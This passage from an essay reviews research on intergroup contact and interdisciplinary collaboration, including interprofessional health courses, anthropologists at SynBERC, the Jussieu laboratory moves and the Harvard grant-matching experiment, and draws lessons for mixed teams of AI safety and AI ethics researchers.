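Bristol's organisers kept reminding students of their professions, while Birmingham's teachers encouraged them to think of themselves as community mental health workers. Social psychologists disagree about which approach is better, although both sides start from social identity theory. Henri Tajfel and John Turner, who developed the theory, argued that people base part of their self-respect on the groups they belong to, and so want those groups to compare well with others. Tajfel and colleagues arbitrarily divided schoolboys into two groups and asked them to share out money. The boys favoured their own group, even when another choice would have brought it more money but a smaller lead over the other group.

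If an arbitrary label can produce favouritism, one solution is to change the label. In Samuel Gaertner and John Dovidio's common ingroup identity model, members of both groups come to see themselves as one larger group, and the favouritism they showed their old group extends to everyone in the new one. Nurses and social workers, for example, would both become "mental health workers". This only works if people want the new label. Carpenter and Dickinson suggest that "psychological therapist" might appeal more because it sounds more prestigious.

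Hewstone and Brown preferred to keep the groups distinct and have each recognised for its own strengths, which they called mutual intergroup differentiation. If doctors and nurses agree that nurses communicate better and doctors are more confident, both can be proud of their profession without looking down on the other. Keeping the groups visible should also help students generalise from one person to a profession, since a medical student who thinks of her social work partner only as "Bill" learns nothing about social workers as a group.

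The best evidence for Hewstone and Brown's view is that people generalise more from a person to a group when they know the person belongs to it and see them as typical of it. The experiment with Dutch students and a Turkish partner showed that knowing the person's group matters, and later work by Brown and colleagues supports the role of typicality. The Bristol results also fit, because nurses and medical students agreed about what each profession did best, and negative stereotypes of the other profession weakened even though the leaders emphasised differences. Pettigrew had recommended keeping group labels in the background until people know each other, but the Bristol students used them from the start without obvious harm, though their groups had no violent history.

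Visible labels also carry a risk. Dickinson cites research linking clear group boundaries to distrust. Stressing differences can also make people more anxious about meeting. Some medical students dreaded sessions of "doctor bashing" with the social work students, and some social work students admitted being prejudiced against doctors.

The case for a shared identity rests more on laboratory experiments with temporary groups, and Brown doubts that their results apply to professions with long histories and separate careers. The Birmingham results partly support him, since students' identification with their own profession had fallen by only about 2% after a year of hearing about their common values. But the students identified more strongly with their workplace teams, which also mixed professions, than with their professions. People can evidently adopt a shared identity when they share a caseload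 and an office, even if lectures about common values do little to create one.

A new shared group can also develop its own outgroup. In group interviews, the Birmingham students described themselves as open-minded and willing to change, unlike the colleagues who had not attended the course. They also rated psychiatrists and psychologists less favourably on several qualities than their colleagues back at work did. Those colleagues may have been thinking of the particular psychiatrist on their team. But if the course did encourage the contrast, members of a mixed AI team might likewise come to see themselves as more reasonable than others in both fields, and grow fond of each other while thinking less of both fields.

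In *Teaching interprofessional collaboration among future healthcare professionals*, Kauff, Bührmann and colleagues (2023) favour a shared identity but describe another way it can fail. Medical students may accept that they and nursing students are all health professionals, yet still think of a doctor as the model health professional. By that standard, nurses look like inferior doctors. Researchers have found a similar effect among primary and high-school teachers. Kauff and colleagues propose defining the shared group by its variety, so that no single profession can be the model for it.

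The same could easily happen if a company put everyone under the name "AI safety". Safety researchers would fit the name without changing their work, while an ethics researcher who interviews benefit claimants would have to keep explaining why hers belongs there. A neutral name such as "AI harms" would help a little. It would help more if the company defined the team's work to include both testing whether a model hides what it can do and finding out whom its mistakes hurt.

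In mutual differentiation, the strengths that groups credit to each other can match the existing status ranking. At Birmingham, the other professions willingly credited psychiatrists with academic rigour and leadership, and themselves with interpersonal and practical skills. If safety researchers get credit for rigour and ethics researchers for caring about people, both groups may feel appreciated even though the safety researchers design all the experiments. Many ethics researchers would also find this division insulting, since auditing a model for bias can require difficult statistics.

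In 2002 Hewstone and two colleagues proposed combining the approaches, so that people get to know each other personally while staying aware of each other's groups. This seems the most sensible choice for a small research team. Members who work closely together will get to know each other anyway, but they would have to make a point of mentioning their fields.

### When participants go back to work

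Equal status on a course may not last long after the course ends. Commenting on the Birmingham study, the health researcher Sara Kreindler and colleagues wrote that attitudes formed in an equal-status "bubble" may "evaporate when participants return to the real world" (quoted by Carpenter and Dickinson). A psychiatrist who plans a case with a nurse as an equal on the course can still overrule her at work.

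At an Australian university, dental students who took a course with medical students felt like "second class citizens" because the organisers had designed it around the medical students' needs. The two groups attended the same lectures but separated for small-group work, where they might have made friends.

The most recent of the reviews, *How does interprofessional education affect attitudes towards interprofessional collaboration?* (Grand-Guillaume-Perrenoud, Cignacco and colleagues, 2024), covers 23 studies with mixed results. Attitudes often improved by the end of a course, but few studies checked whether the change lasted. One of those few looked at a Canadian training day for doctors, dentists, nurses and others. Participants became keener on working together, but six months later their scores had returned to their starting level, possibly because of their workplace culture.

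Several of the studies found less change among doctors than among the professions they worked with. After a three-hour workshop in Sydney, nursing and pharmacy students had better attitudes to working with other professions, but medical students did not. In an American course, students came to think better of nurses but not of doctors. The pattern isn't universal, but it resembles the results of the experiments in Lebanon and West Bengal, where contact helped the dominant group least.

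The largest and most discouraging comparison, *Moderating the stereotypical views of health and social care students*, followed 580 students at two English universities who took joint units in their first, second and final years, in mixed groups of 10 to 12. It compared them with 672 students from the previous year's intake, who had no joint units. In both cohorts, the pattern of stereotypes was much the same at graduation as on arrival. But students who had taken the joint units lowered their ratings of other professions more often, and none of their ratings rose significantly.

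These students may have become more realistic and less extreme in their views, as the researchers suggest, but the joint units don't seem to be why opinions became less extreme, because the gap between a profession's best and worst ratings narrowed for six of the nine professions in both groups. A simpler interpretation is that the students who learned together ended up slightly less impressed with each other. About half of those who completed the first questionnaire never completed the second, and the groups had different mixes of professions, so the difference between the groups could have other causes.

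The same paper notes that three of the earlier studies that found improvement tested courses of two weeks or less, while the three that found no change or a worsening tested courses of at least a term. *Professional stereotyping and interprofessional education* (Mandy, Milton and Mandy, 2004) reports that physiotherapy and podiatry students on one of the long courses had stronger stereotypes of each other after a semester. Short courses may get better results because researchers measure attitudes while students are still enthusiastic. Most of the long courses probably involved much less shared work than a research team's daily routine does, so their results don't show that mixed teams should be short-lived.

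Kreindler and colleagues also objected to the emphasis on stereotypes. They saw stereotypes as a symptom of how professions are organised, so they thought changing the workplace mattered more than changing people's opinions. They thought the Birmingham evaluators had understated their own results, because teams worked better after the course and their clients' lives improved. These gains may not have come from contact between professions, because the course also taught cognitive behavioural therapy and ways of working with patients' families, and students reported using both more often by the end of the first year. Still, the Birmingham results show that a course can be worth running even if its students never change their opinion of psychiatrists.

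### Who volunteers for a mixed team

If a company invites applications for a mixed team of safety and ethics researchers, most applicants will probably already read the other field's papers. They will be pleasant to work with, and the project may go well. But as a way of improving relations between the two fields, it has the same weakness as the Birmingham course, because the team's members can treat each other as exceptions within their fields.

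Volunteers also have little room to improve. The health workers who volunteered for an eight-hour course designed around contact theory were so positive at the start that their scores hardly rose. A survey of a mixed AI team could show equally little change even if its members worked together very well.

Bristol avoided the problem by making everyone attend. A university can require that of students for two and a half days, but a company that forces unwilling researchers to share a project for a year may lose them, or cause bad encounters, which affect people more than good ones do. A compromise would be to ask each field to nominate people whose judgement it respects, including at least one with doubts about the other field. If an ethics researcher known to be sceptical of catastrophic risk comes to think well of a safety colleague, other ethics researchers can't easily dismiss that as the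 opinion of someone who was already sympathetic.

Volunteers can also seem more typical by voicing the views they share with others in their field. An ethics researcher who takes catastrophic risk seriously may still think that companies exaggerate what their models can do. If she says so, her safety colleagues will find it harder to treat her as an exception to her field. The Bristol instruction to speak "as a social worker" had this purpose. Ethics researchers would find such an instruction harder to follow because they disagree with one another about so much. Carpenter and Dickinson also warn against leaving anyone as the only representative of a profession. Having two or three ethics researchers on the team avoids this, so that none of them has to speak for the whole field.

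A mixed team can recruit typical researchers without seeking out hostile ones. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh found that papers in each field usually ignore the other field and rarely attack it. Judging by what they publish, typical safety researchers have never given ethics research much thought, and typical ethics researchers have never given safety research much thought. Such people are unlikely to volunteer for a mixed team, but they might well agree to join one if a manager they trusted asked them.

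## Anthropologists inside a synthetic biology research centre

Unlike students on a joint course, who return to their own professions when it ends, researchers who share a large project may stay together for years, and someone has to decide who leads it, how to divide the money and whose questions to pursue. The American Synthetic Biology Engineering Research Center (SynBERC) tried to turn biology into an engineering discipline, with standard parts that people could combine to make cells do useful things. In 2006 the anthropologist Paul Rabinow and his colleague Gaymon Bennett joined it to work on ethics alongside the biologists. Five years later Rabinow resigned and called the biologists irresponsible, while the centre's director said Rabinow had failed to do his job.

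### What Rabinow and Bennett meant by collaboration

SynBERC brought together laboratories at Berkeley, MIT, Harvard and two other universities. The National Science Foundation (NSF), the government agency that funded it, required the centre to study the ethical, security and social aspects of its work. SynBERC therefore had a research programme called Human Practices, which Rabinow led, alongside three programmes on engineering cells. Rabinow and Bennett (2007), in *From Bio-Ethics to Human Practice*, described ethics as an "integral and co-equal" part of the centre.

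Rabinow and Bennett wanted to avoid two older arrangements. The Human Genome Project's programme on ethical, legal and social implications (ELSI) had studied the science's effects from outside the laboratories. Expert commissions usually met briefly, published a report and disbanded. Rabinow and Bennett thought collaboration required "more than observation and advice". They planned for biologists and anthropologists to examine the research together as it unfolded, change its direction where necessary, and adjust their own working habits.

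One of their examples shows how this might work. The laboratory of Jay Keasling, SynBERC's director, had engineered microbes to make the malaria drug artemisinin cheaply. Public health critics worried that people would overuse the drug and the parasite would become resistant sooner. According to Rabinow and Bennett, the biologists accepted this ethical concern while the design could still be changed, and tried to design the product for use in combination with other drugs.

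They were much vaguer about what they themselves would produce, and their paper didn't specify what they would deliver by the end of the year. They promised to invent new ethical "equipment", meaning practices that connect factual claims, feelings and ethical commitments. Informed consent is an older example, since it combines the claim that people are autonomous with outrage at past abuses and a commitment to prevent new ones. But Rabinow and Bennett wrote that they didn't yet know what form the new equipment would take. They thought this was unavoidable, because nobody could identify the problems of synthetic biology before they arose.

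### Two accounts of how it ended

Jennifer Gollan interviewed both sides for the *New York Times*, in an article that GMWatch reposted in full as *Lab fight raises U.S. security issues* (2011). The dispute was mainly about security. Rabinow feared that someone could order harmless-looking DNA sequences from a commercial supplier and assemble them into a deadly virus. He said he had used memos, papers and private conversations with Keasling to outline practical ways to improve security and preparedness, and that the centre had largely ignored his proposals.

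Keasling thought the idea of a terrorist ordering custom sequences from a company was "kind of far-fetched". He said Rabinow had neither communicated what he wanted to do nor done it. SynBERC's administrative director, Kevin Costa, complained that Rabinow never wrote a handbook that scientists and companies could understand. Companies had asked for advice on communicating with the public in a disaster, and Costa said they never got it. Rabinow replied that his work was not hard to understand and that a communication plan was not his responsibility.

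In March 2010 the NSF reported that some of the research on security and risk seemed "primarily observational", and that progress would require a change in leadership. The criticism was awkward for Rabinow, who had promised more than observation. Six months later Drew Endy, a bioengineer at Stanford and already SynBERC's strategic director, replaced him as head of the programme. Rabinow stayed on as a researcher until July 2011, then left, as did three of his doctoral students. *Synthetic Collaborations and Experimental Human Science* (Sharp, 2012), a sympathetic review of Rabinow and Bennett's book about the experience, calls his removal "mysterious and largely unexplained". The NSF had given a reason in its March report, though its spokeswoman wouldn't discuss it with Gollan.

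The two accounts conflict less than they appear to. Costa said the biologists were waiting for Rabinow to lead, while Rabinow was waiting for them to show more enthusiasm. He also said that nobody had championed the security proposals, including Rabinow and Costa's own director, Keasling. It may not have been clear who was responsible for security. OpenWetWare's *SynBERC:Human Practice*, a page on a wiki for biologists, assigns security, environmental and health risks to Kenneth Oye of MIT, and "ethics and ontology" to Rabinow. But Gollan reported that SynBERC had hired Rabinow to evaluate security as well as ethics. If both descriptions are accurate, each side could reasonably have expected someone else to write the handbook.

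In his doctoral thesis, *Bio-fabrication*, Bennett (2011) also admits that the first phase of Human Practices met neither his and Rabinow's expectations nor those of the biologists or the NSF. He blames unequal authority and status, but also what both biologists and social scientists had been trained to do and not do. Yet when SynBERC's research director expressed regret that the experiment had failed, Bennett disagreed vehemently. He considered it a success because it had revealed the obstacles to collaboration. That is a fair defence of the experiment as anthropology, but by this standard almost any well-documented failure would be a success, so it doesn't help a manager who wants the two groups to work together.

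AI researchers may be surprised that in the SynBERC dispute the ethics side warned of a catastrophe and the engineers found it far-fetched, since in AI it is often ethics researchers who think the catastrophe is speculative. Training in engineering or the humanities evidently doesn't determine people's positions on extreme risks, and either side of a mixed team could come to feel that the other won't take a danger seriously.

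### Allport's conditions at SynBERC

Rabinow and Keasling were both Berkeley professors with similar rank outside the project, but they did not have equal status within it. Keasling ran the centre, and Rabinow made recommendations to him. Rabinow received about $723,000 over five years, roughly 3% of the NSF's $23.3 million grant. Nothing in either account suggests that he could stop or redesign a biological project, whereas the centre could and did replace him.

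The goals differed too. The biologists wanted to make living things easy to engineer. Rabinow and Bennett wanted science to contribute to human flourishing, and considered it an open question whether synthetic biology would. These goals are compatible, but they don't give biologists and anthropologists a specific project to finish together. A biosecurity handbook might have been such a project if the two sides had agreed on what should go in it.

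The biologists also had little need to cooperate with the anthropologists. SynBERC needed an ethics programme to satisfy its funder, but a biologist could build a working genetic part without speaking to an anthropologist. The anthropologists did need the biologists, because they couldn't study research as it happened without access to the laboratories. One-way dependence is weaker than the mutual dependence Allport had in mind, and the side that can manage alone has little reason to put up with the other when relations get difficult.

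Support from authorities was the condition closest to being met, since the NSF had insisted on including ethics. But the NSF had not committed itself to Rabinow's approach, and it eventually asked for a different leader. The scientists' own customs seem to have offered less support. Sharp reports from the book that biologists met the anthropologists' concerns with dismissal, lack of interest and sometimes open hostility.

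Hewstone and Brown added that participants should expect the contact to go well, but Bennett did not expect it to. His earlier work on stem cell ethics had led him to think that elite American biologists were unlikely to put in the effort that collaboration required, and he writes that he and Rabinow began with poor chances of success. He may have been right, but people who expect a cold reception may also notice every sign of one and make less effort to be understood.

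The result was poor, as contact theory would predict, but the case is a weak test of the theory. Most of the detailed evidence comes from Rabinow and Bennett, and the biologists' side comes largely from a few quotations in a newspaper. Nobody asked the biologists what they thought of anthropologists before and after the project. So many conditions were missing at once that nobody can say which mattered most, and a clash of personalities could have produced a similar result.

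### What other biologists concluded, and who stayed

The quarrel also affected people trying to build such collaborations elsewhere, according to the sociologists Balmer and Bulpin, who reviewed Rabinow and Bennett's book, *Designing Human Practices* (2012), while working on similar collaborations in Britain. They report that some synthetic biologists considered the book deliberately obscure and others called it an undignified airing of dirty laundry. In conversation, Rabinow's name had become shorthand for scientists' anxieties about what social scientists were doing in their field.

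In contact theory's terms, this is generalisation that worsens attitudes instead of improving them. Many biologists had probably never worked with another anthropologist, so they could easily judge all anthropologists by the one they had heard about. People may see a friendly colleague as an exception, as a social worker saw the nurses on the Birmingham course, but a quarrelsome one confirms their existing fears. If a company's first mixed AI team ended in public resignations, researchers at other companies might well cite it for years as proof that the two fields can't work together.

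Balmer and Bulpin admire much of the book, but they criticise Rabinow and Bennett for ignoring much of the earlier research on collaboration between social and natural scientists, and perhaps reading it uncharitably. They also find the book hard going for readers who don't know the pair's previous work. The biologists' complaint that they couldn't understand it deserves some weight, since two sympathetic sociologists struggled with it too.

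Other social scientists stayed at SynBERC and got on better. Oye, Palmer and Evans (2019) draw on their time as investigators there in *Designing Institutions and Processes to Enable Integrative Programs on the Societal Aspects*, a memo for the NSF. Over the centre's life, the share of NSF money that went to social science and the humanities rose from about 10% to about 25%. Relationships with the biologists took years to develop, but they outlasted the centre. Researchers worked on questions close to what Rabinow had worried about, such as how to govern gene drives (genetic changes that spread through wild populations) and how DNA suppliers should screen orders. *Synberc (Synthetic Biology Research Center)*, a history by the centre's successor, EBRC, describes an integrated "Policy & Practices" group that covered biosafety, regulation, ownership and the training of leaders.

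Oye and colleagues had an interest in presenting this work favourably, because their memo asks the NSF to include more of it in future institutes, but they still call SynBERC "integrated but unequal". Even with a quarter of the budget, the social scientists had to find outside money. They also relied on the centre's industrial advisers to persuade the scientists that the social scientists' work mattered.

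Comparing Rabinow with Oye is the most useful part of the case, because they worked under the same director and funder. Oye's group also had unequal status and still collaborated, so unequal status can't have made collaboration impossible. One plausible explanation for the difference is that biologists and companies could use advice on patents or screening but could not see a use for a new concept of ethical equipment. Time may also have helped, since Rabinow left about halfway through the centre's ten years and the social scientists' budget grew. The risk of giving useful advice is that the researchers who pay for it also choose the questions.

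Social scientists can get more freedom by working separately, but then they have less influence. Oye and colleagues compare SynBERC with two centres that the NSF set up to study nanotechnology and society. Researchers there had large budgets for several years and considerable freedom to choose their topics, but they worked far from the laboratories and heard about important developments too late to influence them. The memo recommends placing social scientists inside large scientific projects, as SynBERC did, but giving them the money and autonomy that the nanotechnology centres had. It also proposes that scientists and social scientists report to the funder together. Joint reporting would give biologists a reason to care about the quality of the social scientists' work, a reason SynBERC's biologists apparently lacked.

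### Critics, cheerleaders and late additions

British social scientists who worked with synthetic biologists had many of the same difficulties. *Five rules of thumb for post-ELSI interdisciplinary collaborations* (Balmer, Calvert and colleagues, 2016) draws on its ten authors' combined experience of more than 48 years of such work. They found that scientists and funders tended to assign them a role before they arrived. Some roles were negative, such as the critic who objects to everything, or the "foreteller" who is expected to predict bad consequences because the funder wants a list of them. Others were positive, such as the yes-man who is expected to support the project's aims. Sometimes a social scientist was there mostly for show, invited at the last minute because a grant application needed one.

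Bennett met a related expectation in California, where engineers tended to think of ethics as a way to reassure the public. In 2010 he became head of Human Practices at the BIOFAB, a new facility that set out to mass-produce standard genetic parts. One of its directors said publicly that Bennett kept the engineers "from slipping into nerd rapture". The other said more privately that he wanted Bennett around because it was useful. Neither description defined his daily work or which decisions he should have a say in. Bennett left after little more than a year.

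These roles matter for contact theory because a person can be present for years without having equal status. A critic who comments on finished work can't change the design, and someone recruited to reassure the public can't easily announce a problem. The contact may even strengthen stereotypes, since a biologist who only hears objections from one sociologist will reasonably expect them from all sociologists.

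Balmer and colleagues propose five rules:

- *Experiment together.* Scientists should commit themselves to changing some of their own working practices before the grant is awarded, and social scientists should often refuse last-minute invitations.
- *Take risks.* Social scientists should try other ways of presenting their work, including art and design. Funders and universities should protect junior researchers, who risk most when a natural scientist's grant pays their salary and their discipline gives little credit for joint papers.
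- *Reflect on the collaboration together.* Everyone involved should regularly discuss how it is going, including whose contributions get credit.
- *Talk about goals you don't share.* A frank discussion may not produce agreement, but it can produce mutual understanding.
- *Be neighbourly.* Partners should stay close and respect their differences without hiding conflicts or accepting unfair treatment.

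The rule about goals is the most debatable. Balmer and colleagues cite other researchers who think it is sometimes better to conceal some aims. They reply that concealment becomes unbearable in a long collaboration, and that openness is generally worth the risk even when it ends the relationship. The SynBERC case gives their view some support. Rabinow and Bennett had published their aims, but the argument about the handbook suggests that the two sides never settled what those aims meant in practice.

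Nobody has tested the rules by giving them to some teams and not to others. Social scientists also wrote all of them. Synthetic biologists might write a different list, perhaps starting with a request for clearer prose. Balmer and colleagues answer that scientists expect social science to be easy to read while writing papers that outsiders can't follow, and that social scientists spend far more time learning about science than scientists spend learning about social science. They seem right, but a junior sociologist who needs a busy biologist's attention will still have to write clearly.

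### Fisher's laboratory placements

Erik Fisher, at Arizona State University, took a more modest approach. His Socio-Technical Integration Research project (STIR), also funded by the NSF, placed ten doctoral researchers in laboratories around the world. According to STIR's website, a typical placement lasted 12 weeks, and the visitors often helped with the laboratory's work. Fisher called the method midstream modulation. "Midstream" refers to the period after research is funded and before its results are used. Flipse and colleagues explain that the aim was to broaden scientists' decisions gradually, without radically changing the research.

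The visitor's main tool was a sheet of paper divided into four boxes. When a scientist had a decision to make, the two of them wrote down the decision, the considerations that affected it, the alternatives and the scientist's choice. They repeated this as the work went on, to see whether writing the considerations down changed later choices.

Fisher's favourite example came from his own doctoral research in an engineering laboratory in Colorado. Stavrianakis heard him describe it at a training workshop and recounts it in *From Anthropologist to Actant (and Back to Anthropology)* (2015). A doctoral student remarked that a material he was using was "messy". His supervisor's experimental design specified only that material, but Fisher kept asking why he used it and what the alternatives were. After a few weeks the student chose a different material, which worked better and was less harmful to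 the environment. The change opened a new line of research for the whole laboratory. Fisher hoped that results like this would disprove the belief that social scientists slow research down.

This is a better outcome than anything Rabinow reported, probably partly because of the method. The student and Fisher worked repeatedly on a concrete problem they shared. Fisher needed no authority over the laboratory, and the student was free to ignore him. But this is one success that the designer of the method selected, and the student might have replaced a messy material anyway. The student's decision to change the material also doesn't show whether the engineers came to think better of social scientists in general.

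Stavrianakis, one of Fisher's ten researchers, had a less happy experience. He was also one of the students who later resigned from SynBERC, so he may have been more critical than most. In a laboratory in Basel, a scientist he calls Sven asked him why researchers had made a pig that glowed. Before Stavrianakis could say much, Sven answered that they did it because they could and because it was fun. Stavrianakis asked whether his own work needed further justification. Sven said it didn't and left.

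Stavrianakis objects that the four boxes helped scientists think about their own decisions but left no place for the anthropologist's thinking. In his view, a worthwhile collaboration lets two kinds of people identify a problem that neither could have identified before working together. In STIR, the visitor could only help with problems that the laboratory already recognised, so he felt that he had become an instrument for adjusting someone else's research. His standard for collaboration is demanding, and the student in Colorado got a better material without meeting it. But Stavrianakis does identify what Fisher gave up to make the placements work, since Fisher obtained a common goal by adopting the laboratory's.

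An ethics researcher who joined a safety team on Fisher's terms could probably improve many of its decisions. If the team were testing a model that advises officials on benefit claims, she could ask who wrote the test cases and whether any claimants had seen them, and the engineers might welcome her help. She would find it harder to ask whether officials should use such a model at all. A safety researcher on an ethics team would face the same limit if she could help improve a bias audit but not ask what the model might do when nobody was auditing it. If neither researcher can raise such questions, a mixed team may get along while its members learn little about why the other field exists.

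## Scientists from different fields in one building or project

SynBERC and Fisher's placements each involved only a few social scientists, so one difficult person could have decided the outcome. Economists and organisation researchers have followed much larger numbers of scientists who came to share a building, a meeting or a grant, and counted their joint papers, grant applications and completed projects. They seldom asked whether the scientists disliked each other's fields, so their results are evidence about cooperation and ties, and only indirectly about hostility.

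### New neighbours on a Paris campus

Scientists who want to work together often try to get offices near each other, which makes it hard to tell whether being close causes collaboration. Laboratories on the Jussieu campus in Paris had to move so that asbestos could be removed, often at short notice and with little say over where they went. France had banned asbestos from public buildings after a 1996 report that it causes cancer, and a separate public body cleared the campus in five waves from 1997 to 2014. *Microgeography and the Direction of Inventive Activity* (Catalini, 2018) used these moves to study 39,527 papers the laboratories published between 1980 and 2010.

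The moves put 383 pairs of laboratories into the same building and separated 248 pairs that had shared one. Becoming neighbours raised the chance that two laboratories would publish together in a given year by about 1.5 percentage points. The average for all pairs was 0.4%, so Catalini describes this as an increase of 3.5 times. The absolute increase is still small, since only one or two more of every 100 new pairs of neighbours would publish together each year.

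Catalini found no rise in joint papers until at least two years after a move. A company that put its safety and ethics researchers in one building would therefore probably see no increase in their joint papers after a year, even if the arrangement was going to work.

Catalini considers two reasons why sharing a building might help scientists work together. It lowers search costs, the effort of finding out what other people do and whether working with them would be worthwhile, and execution costs, the effort of meeting, coordinating and explaining complicated things once a project has begun. If execution costs decided who worked together, laboratories should have stopped collaborating when the moves separated them. Their collaboration showed no clear drop, although the estimates are imprecise. It seems that sharing a building mainly helps scientists find each other, and that they can then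 keep working together from a distance.

Separation did change what the laboratories cited. Those that had been neighbours for five years or more cited literature that was about 20% more similar, even excluding their joint papers, while separated laboratories came to cite less similar literature. Catalini quotes the economist Robert Solow, who had expected to make a career in statistics until he got an office next to Paul Samuelson's and his interests moved towards economics. A mixed AI team might want this effect, since few researchers in either field discuss the other in print. But people who read the same papers are less likely to catch each other's mistakes, which Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh feared would happen if the fields merged.

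The result that looks most encouraging for safety and ethics researchers is also one of the least certain. Laboratories that had worked on dissimilar topics before the moves gained about 1.8 percentage points from becoming neighbours, while those with similar topics gained about 0.6. Catalini concludes that sharing a building helps most when scientists would not otherwise have met. That is plausible, but both estimates have wide margins of error, and the difference between them could easily be due to chance.

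Sharing a building affected the quality of joint work too. When new neighbours published together, they were 1.36 times more likely to produce a paper in the most-cited quarter of their field. They published fewer papers in the quarter below that, and perhaps more in the least-cited quarter. Catalini's explanation is that neighbours can easily start a mediocre project, but can also easily put extra work into a good one.

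Yet the moves didn't increase collaboration between laboratories overall. While a laboratory was away from its original location, the share of campus co-authors from other laboratories on its papers was about two percentage points lower. It gained some partners among its new neighbours but lost more elsewhere on campus. Catalini suspects that laboratories got worse neighbours than they would have chosen. A company faces the same trade-off, because an ethics researcher who moves in with the safety team usually moves away from other ethics researchers.

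The laboratories at Jussieu worked on subjects such as mathematics, physics and chemistry, and nothing in the study suggests that they had been quarrelling. Making collaborators easier to find helps researchers who don't know about each other's work, but it would help much less with an ethics researcher who already knows what the safety team does and thinks it is a waste of money.

### Ninety minutes at Harvard Medical School

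A company can also introduce researchers to each other without having them work in the same place. Boudreau, Brady and colleagues tested this at Harvard Medical School in *A Field Experiment on Search Costs and the Formation of Scientific Collaborations*. The school was offering up to $800,000 in grants for new medical uses of advanced imaging. Good proposals needed people who understood the scanners and people who understood the diseases, and these were usually different people.

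Anyone who wanted to apply had to attend one of three evenings in early 2012. The organisers randomly assigned the 402 participants to rooms of 28 to 43 people. For 45 minutes, half the people in each room stood beside posters describing their ideas while the other half walked around, and then they swapped. Afterwards everyone received a booklet with the posters and contact details from all three evenings, so pairs differed mainly in whether they had been able to talk in the same room.

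Among pairs who attended on the same evening, 0.28% of those in the same room later applied for a grant together, compared with 0.16% of those in different rooms, an increase of 75%. Nineteen same-room pairs applied together, and about 11 would have done so anyway, so the effect comes from roughly eight pairs. The confidence interval for the increase runs from 4% to 112%. Reviewers didn't score the applications from same-room pairs any higher than the others.

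Almost all of the effect came from pairs who worked in the same clinical area, such as two neurologists. Sharing a room raised their chance of applying together from 0.35% to 0.94%, while the estimated effect on pairs from different clinical areas was close to zero. Pairs of one imaging expert and one clinician, the combination the grants most needed, benefited no more than other pairs.

This seems to contradict the findings from Jussieu, where dissimilar laboratories appeared to gain most. One possible reason is that neighbours at Jussieu had years to get to know each other's work, while applications at Harvard were due about four weeks after the meetings. That is long enough for two neurologists to write a proposal, but hardly long enough for a neurologist and an oncologist to learn what the other could contribute.

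In *Engineering serendipity*, Lane, Ganguli and colleagues (2020) followed 306 of the participants for six years, using electronic badges that had recorded who spoke to whom at the meeting. After six years, sharing a room had made no detectable difference to the number of papers an average pair wrote together. Lane and colleagues argue that this average combines opposite effects. People from the same clinical field who talked to each other at the meeting wrote about one paper fewer together than they otherwise would have, and cited each other less, perhaps because they saw each other as rivals. People whose fields partly overlapped wrote 1.2 more papers together.

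The figure of 1.2 papers is uncertain. Only 1.9% of pairs, about 300, had partly overlapping fields, only about 80 of those can have shared a room, and the confidence interval includes zero. A related result rests on more pairs, the roughly one-third that had a moderate number of research topics in common before the meeting. Among these, pairs who talked went on to take up nearly twice as many of each other's topics as pairs who didn't. Pairs with very few or very many topics in common showed no clear change.

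If this holds for AI researchers, an organiser with a single afternoon should not mix people at random, but could invite people from both fields who work on reward modelling. However, roughly a third of the confrontational papers that Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh found were on that subject. The Harvard participants, by contrast, were all hoping for a grant from the same programme.

### Disciplines and distance

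Once people from different fields have started a project, they must agree on who does what, explain their results to each other and notice when one person's change affects another's work. Researchers call the time and effort this takes coordination costs. Jonathon Cummings and Sara Kiesler, who study organisations, tried to find out how much of that time and effort comes from mixing disciplines and how much from working in different places.

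Cummings and Kiesler (2003), in *Coordination and Success in Multidisciplinary Scientific Collaborations*, studied 62 projects that the NSF funded in 1998 and 1999. Projects whose leaders came from more disciplines reported as many good outcomes as the others. Projects whose leaders came from more universities were less well coordinated and reported fewer good outcomes. According to *Taking Stock of the KDI*, the NSF's own account of the funding programme, good outcomes included new ideas, new tools, student training and links with people outside the project. Bringing the researchers together, for instance at a project workshop, appeared to reduce the harm from distance only somewhat.

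*Coordination costs and project outcomes in multi-university collaborations* (Cummings and Kiesler, 2007), a larger study, found a similar result for distance. Across 491 projects, teams did better when they divided responsibility for tasks and passed knowledge to each other. Teams spread over more universities did less of both, and this statistically explained why they achieved less.

With only 62 projects, Cummings and Kiesler could have missed a modest harm from mixing disciplines, and the project researchers were reporting on their own success. Every team had also won a grant, so the study left out people who couldn't agree on a proposal. In a 2008 paper, whose abstract appears in NESCent's *Selected Papers on The Science of Science*, Cummings and Kiesler analysed 3,911 pairs of collaborators and found that disciplinary differences did hurt working relationships, though less for people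 who had worked together before.

Harvard participants who had previously written a paper together were about 12 percentage points more likely to apply for a grant together, which is more than 80 times the effect of sharing a room. Part of this is selection, since people who disliked working together the first time are less likely to try again. Still, a small joint project seems a sensible way to find out which safety and ethics researchers could manage a large one.

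When a joint AI project fails, people could easily blame the difference between fields for problems caused by distance. Suppose a company's safety team works with an ethics group at a university in another country. The ethics researchers wait four months for the company's lawyers to give them access to the model, and the two groups rarely talk outside a monthly video call. If the project disappoints, each side may decide that the other field is impossible to work with, even though two groups of safety researchers would have had the same trouble. One scientist told Cummings and Kiesler that accounting rules and legal barriers had stopped a project from moving its own equipment from one university to another.

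The finding about divided responsibility is harder to apply because dividing the work helps a team produce more, but in the Indian bakery attitudes improved only where the men had to coordinate constantly. A mixed team might get some of both benefits by making one person responsible for the test cases and another for the interviews with claimants, while requiring them to write the scoring guide together.

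Universities also give researchers reasons to stay loyal to their own field. Cummings and Kiesler wrote in 2011 that in almost all universities, disciplinary departments have the power to hire permanent staff, while interdisciplinary centres depend on insecure budgets. A junior ethics researcher who spends three years on a mixed team may therefore have to seek her next job from people who don't value her work there. Meeting Allport's condition of support from authorities would require the department's approval as well as the centre's.

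Cummings and Kiesler also noted that, as far as they knew, nobody had studied scientific teams to test social identity theory's predictions about topics such as team stability. Studies of other kinds of work teams provide more evidence about when members split into camps.

### When several differences line up

How a team's differences are arranged can matter more than the differences themselves. In *Demographic diversity and faultlines*, Lau and Murnighan (1998) introduced the term faultline for a possible split that appears when several differences between members line up. For example, *The consequences of social category faultlines in high- and low-context cultures* compares two teams of four. One has two men aged 50 and two women aged 20. The other has a man and a woman aged 50 and a man and a woman aged 20. Both teams have the same mix of ages and genders, but age and gender divide the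 members into the same two groups only in the first team.

In 2011 Sherry Thatcher and Pankaj Patel pooled 39 studies covering 4,366 teams. Teams with stronger faultlines had more conflict and less cohesion, and their members were less satisfied and performed worse. *Primary health care team faultlines and team performance* says that strong faultlines are most likely at moderate levels of diversity, because a team whose members all differ from one another has no uniform subgroups to split into.

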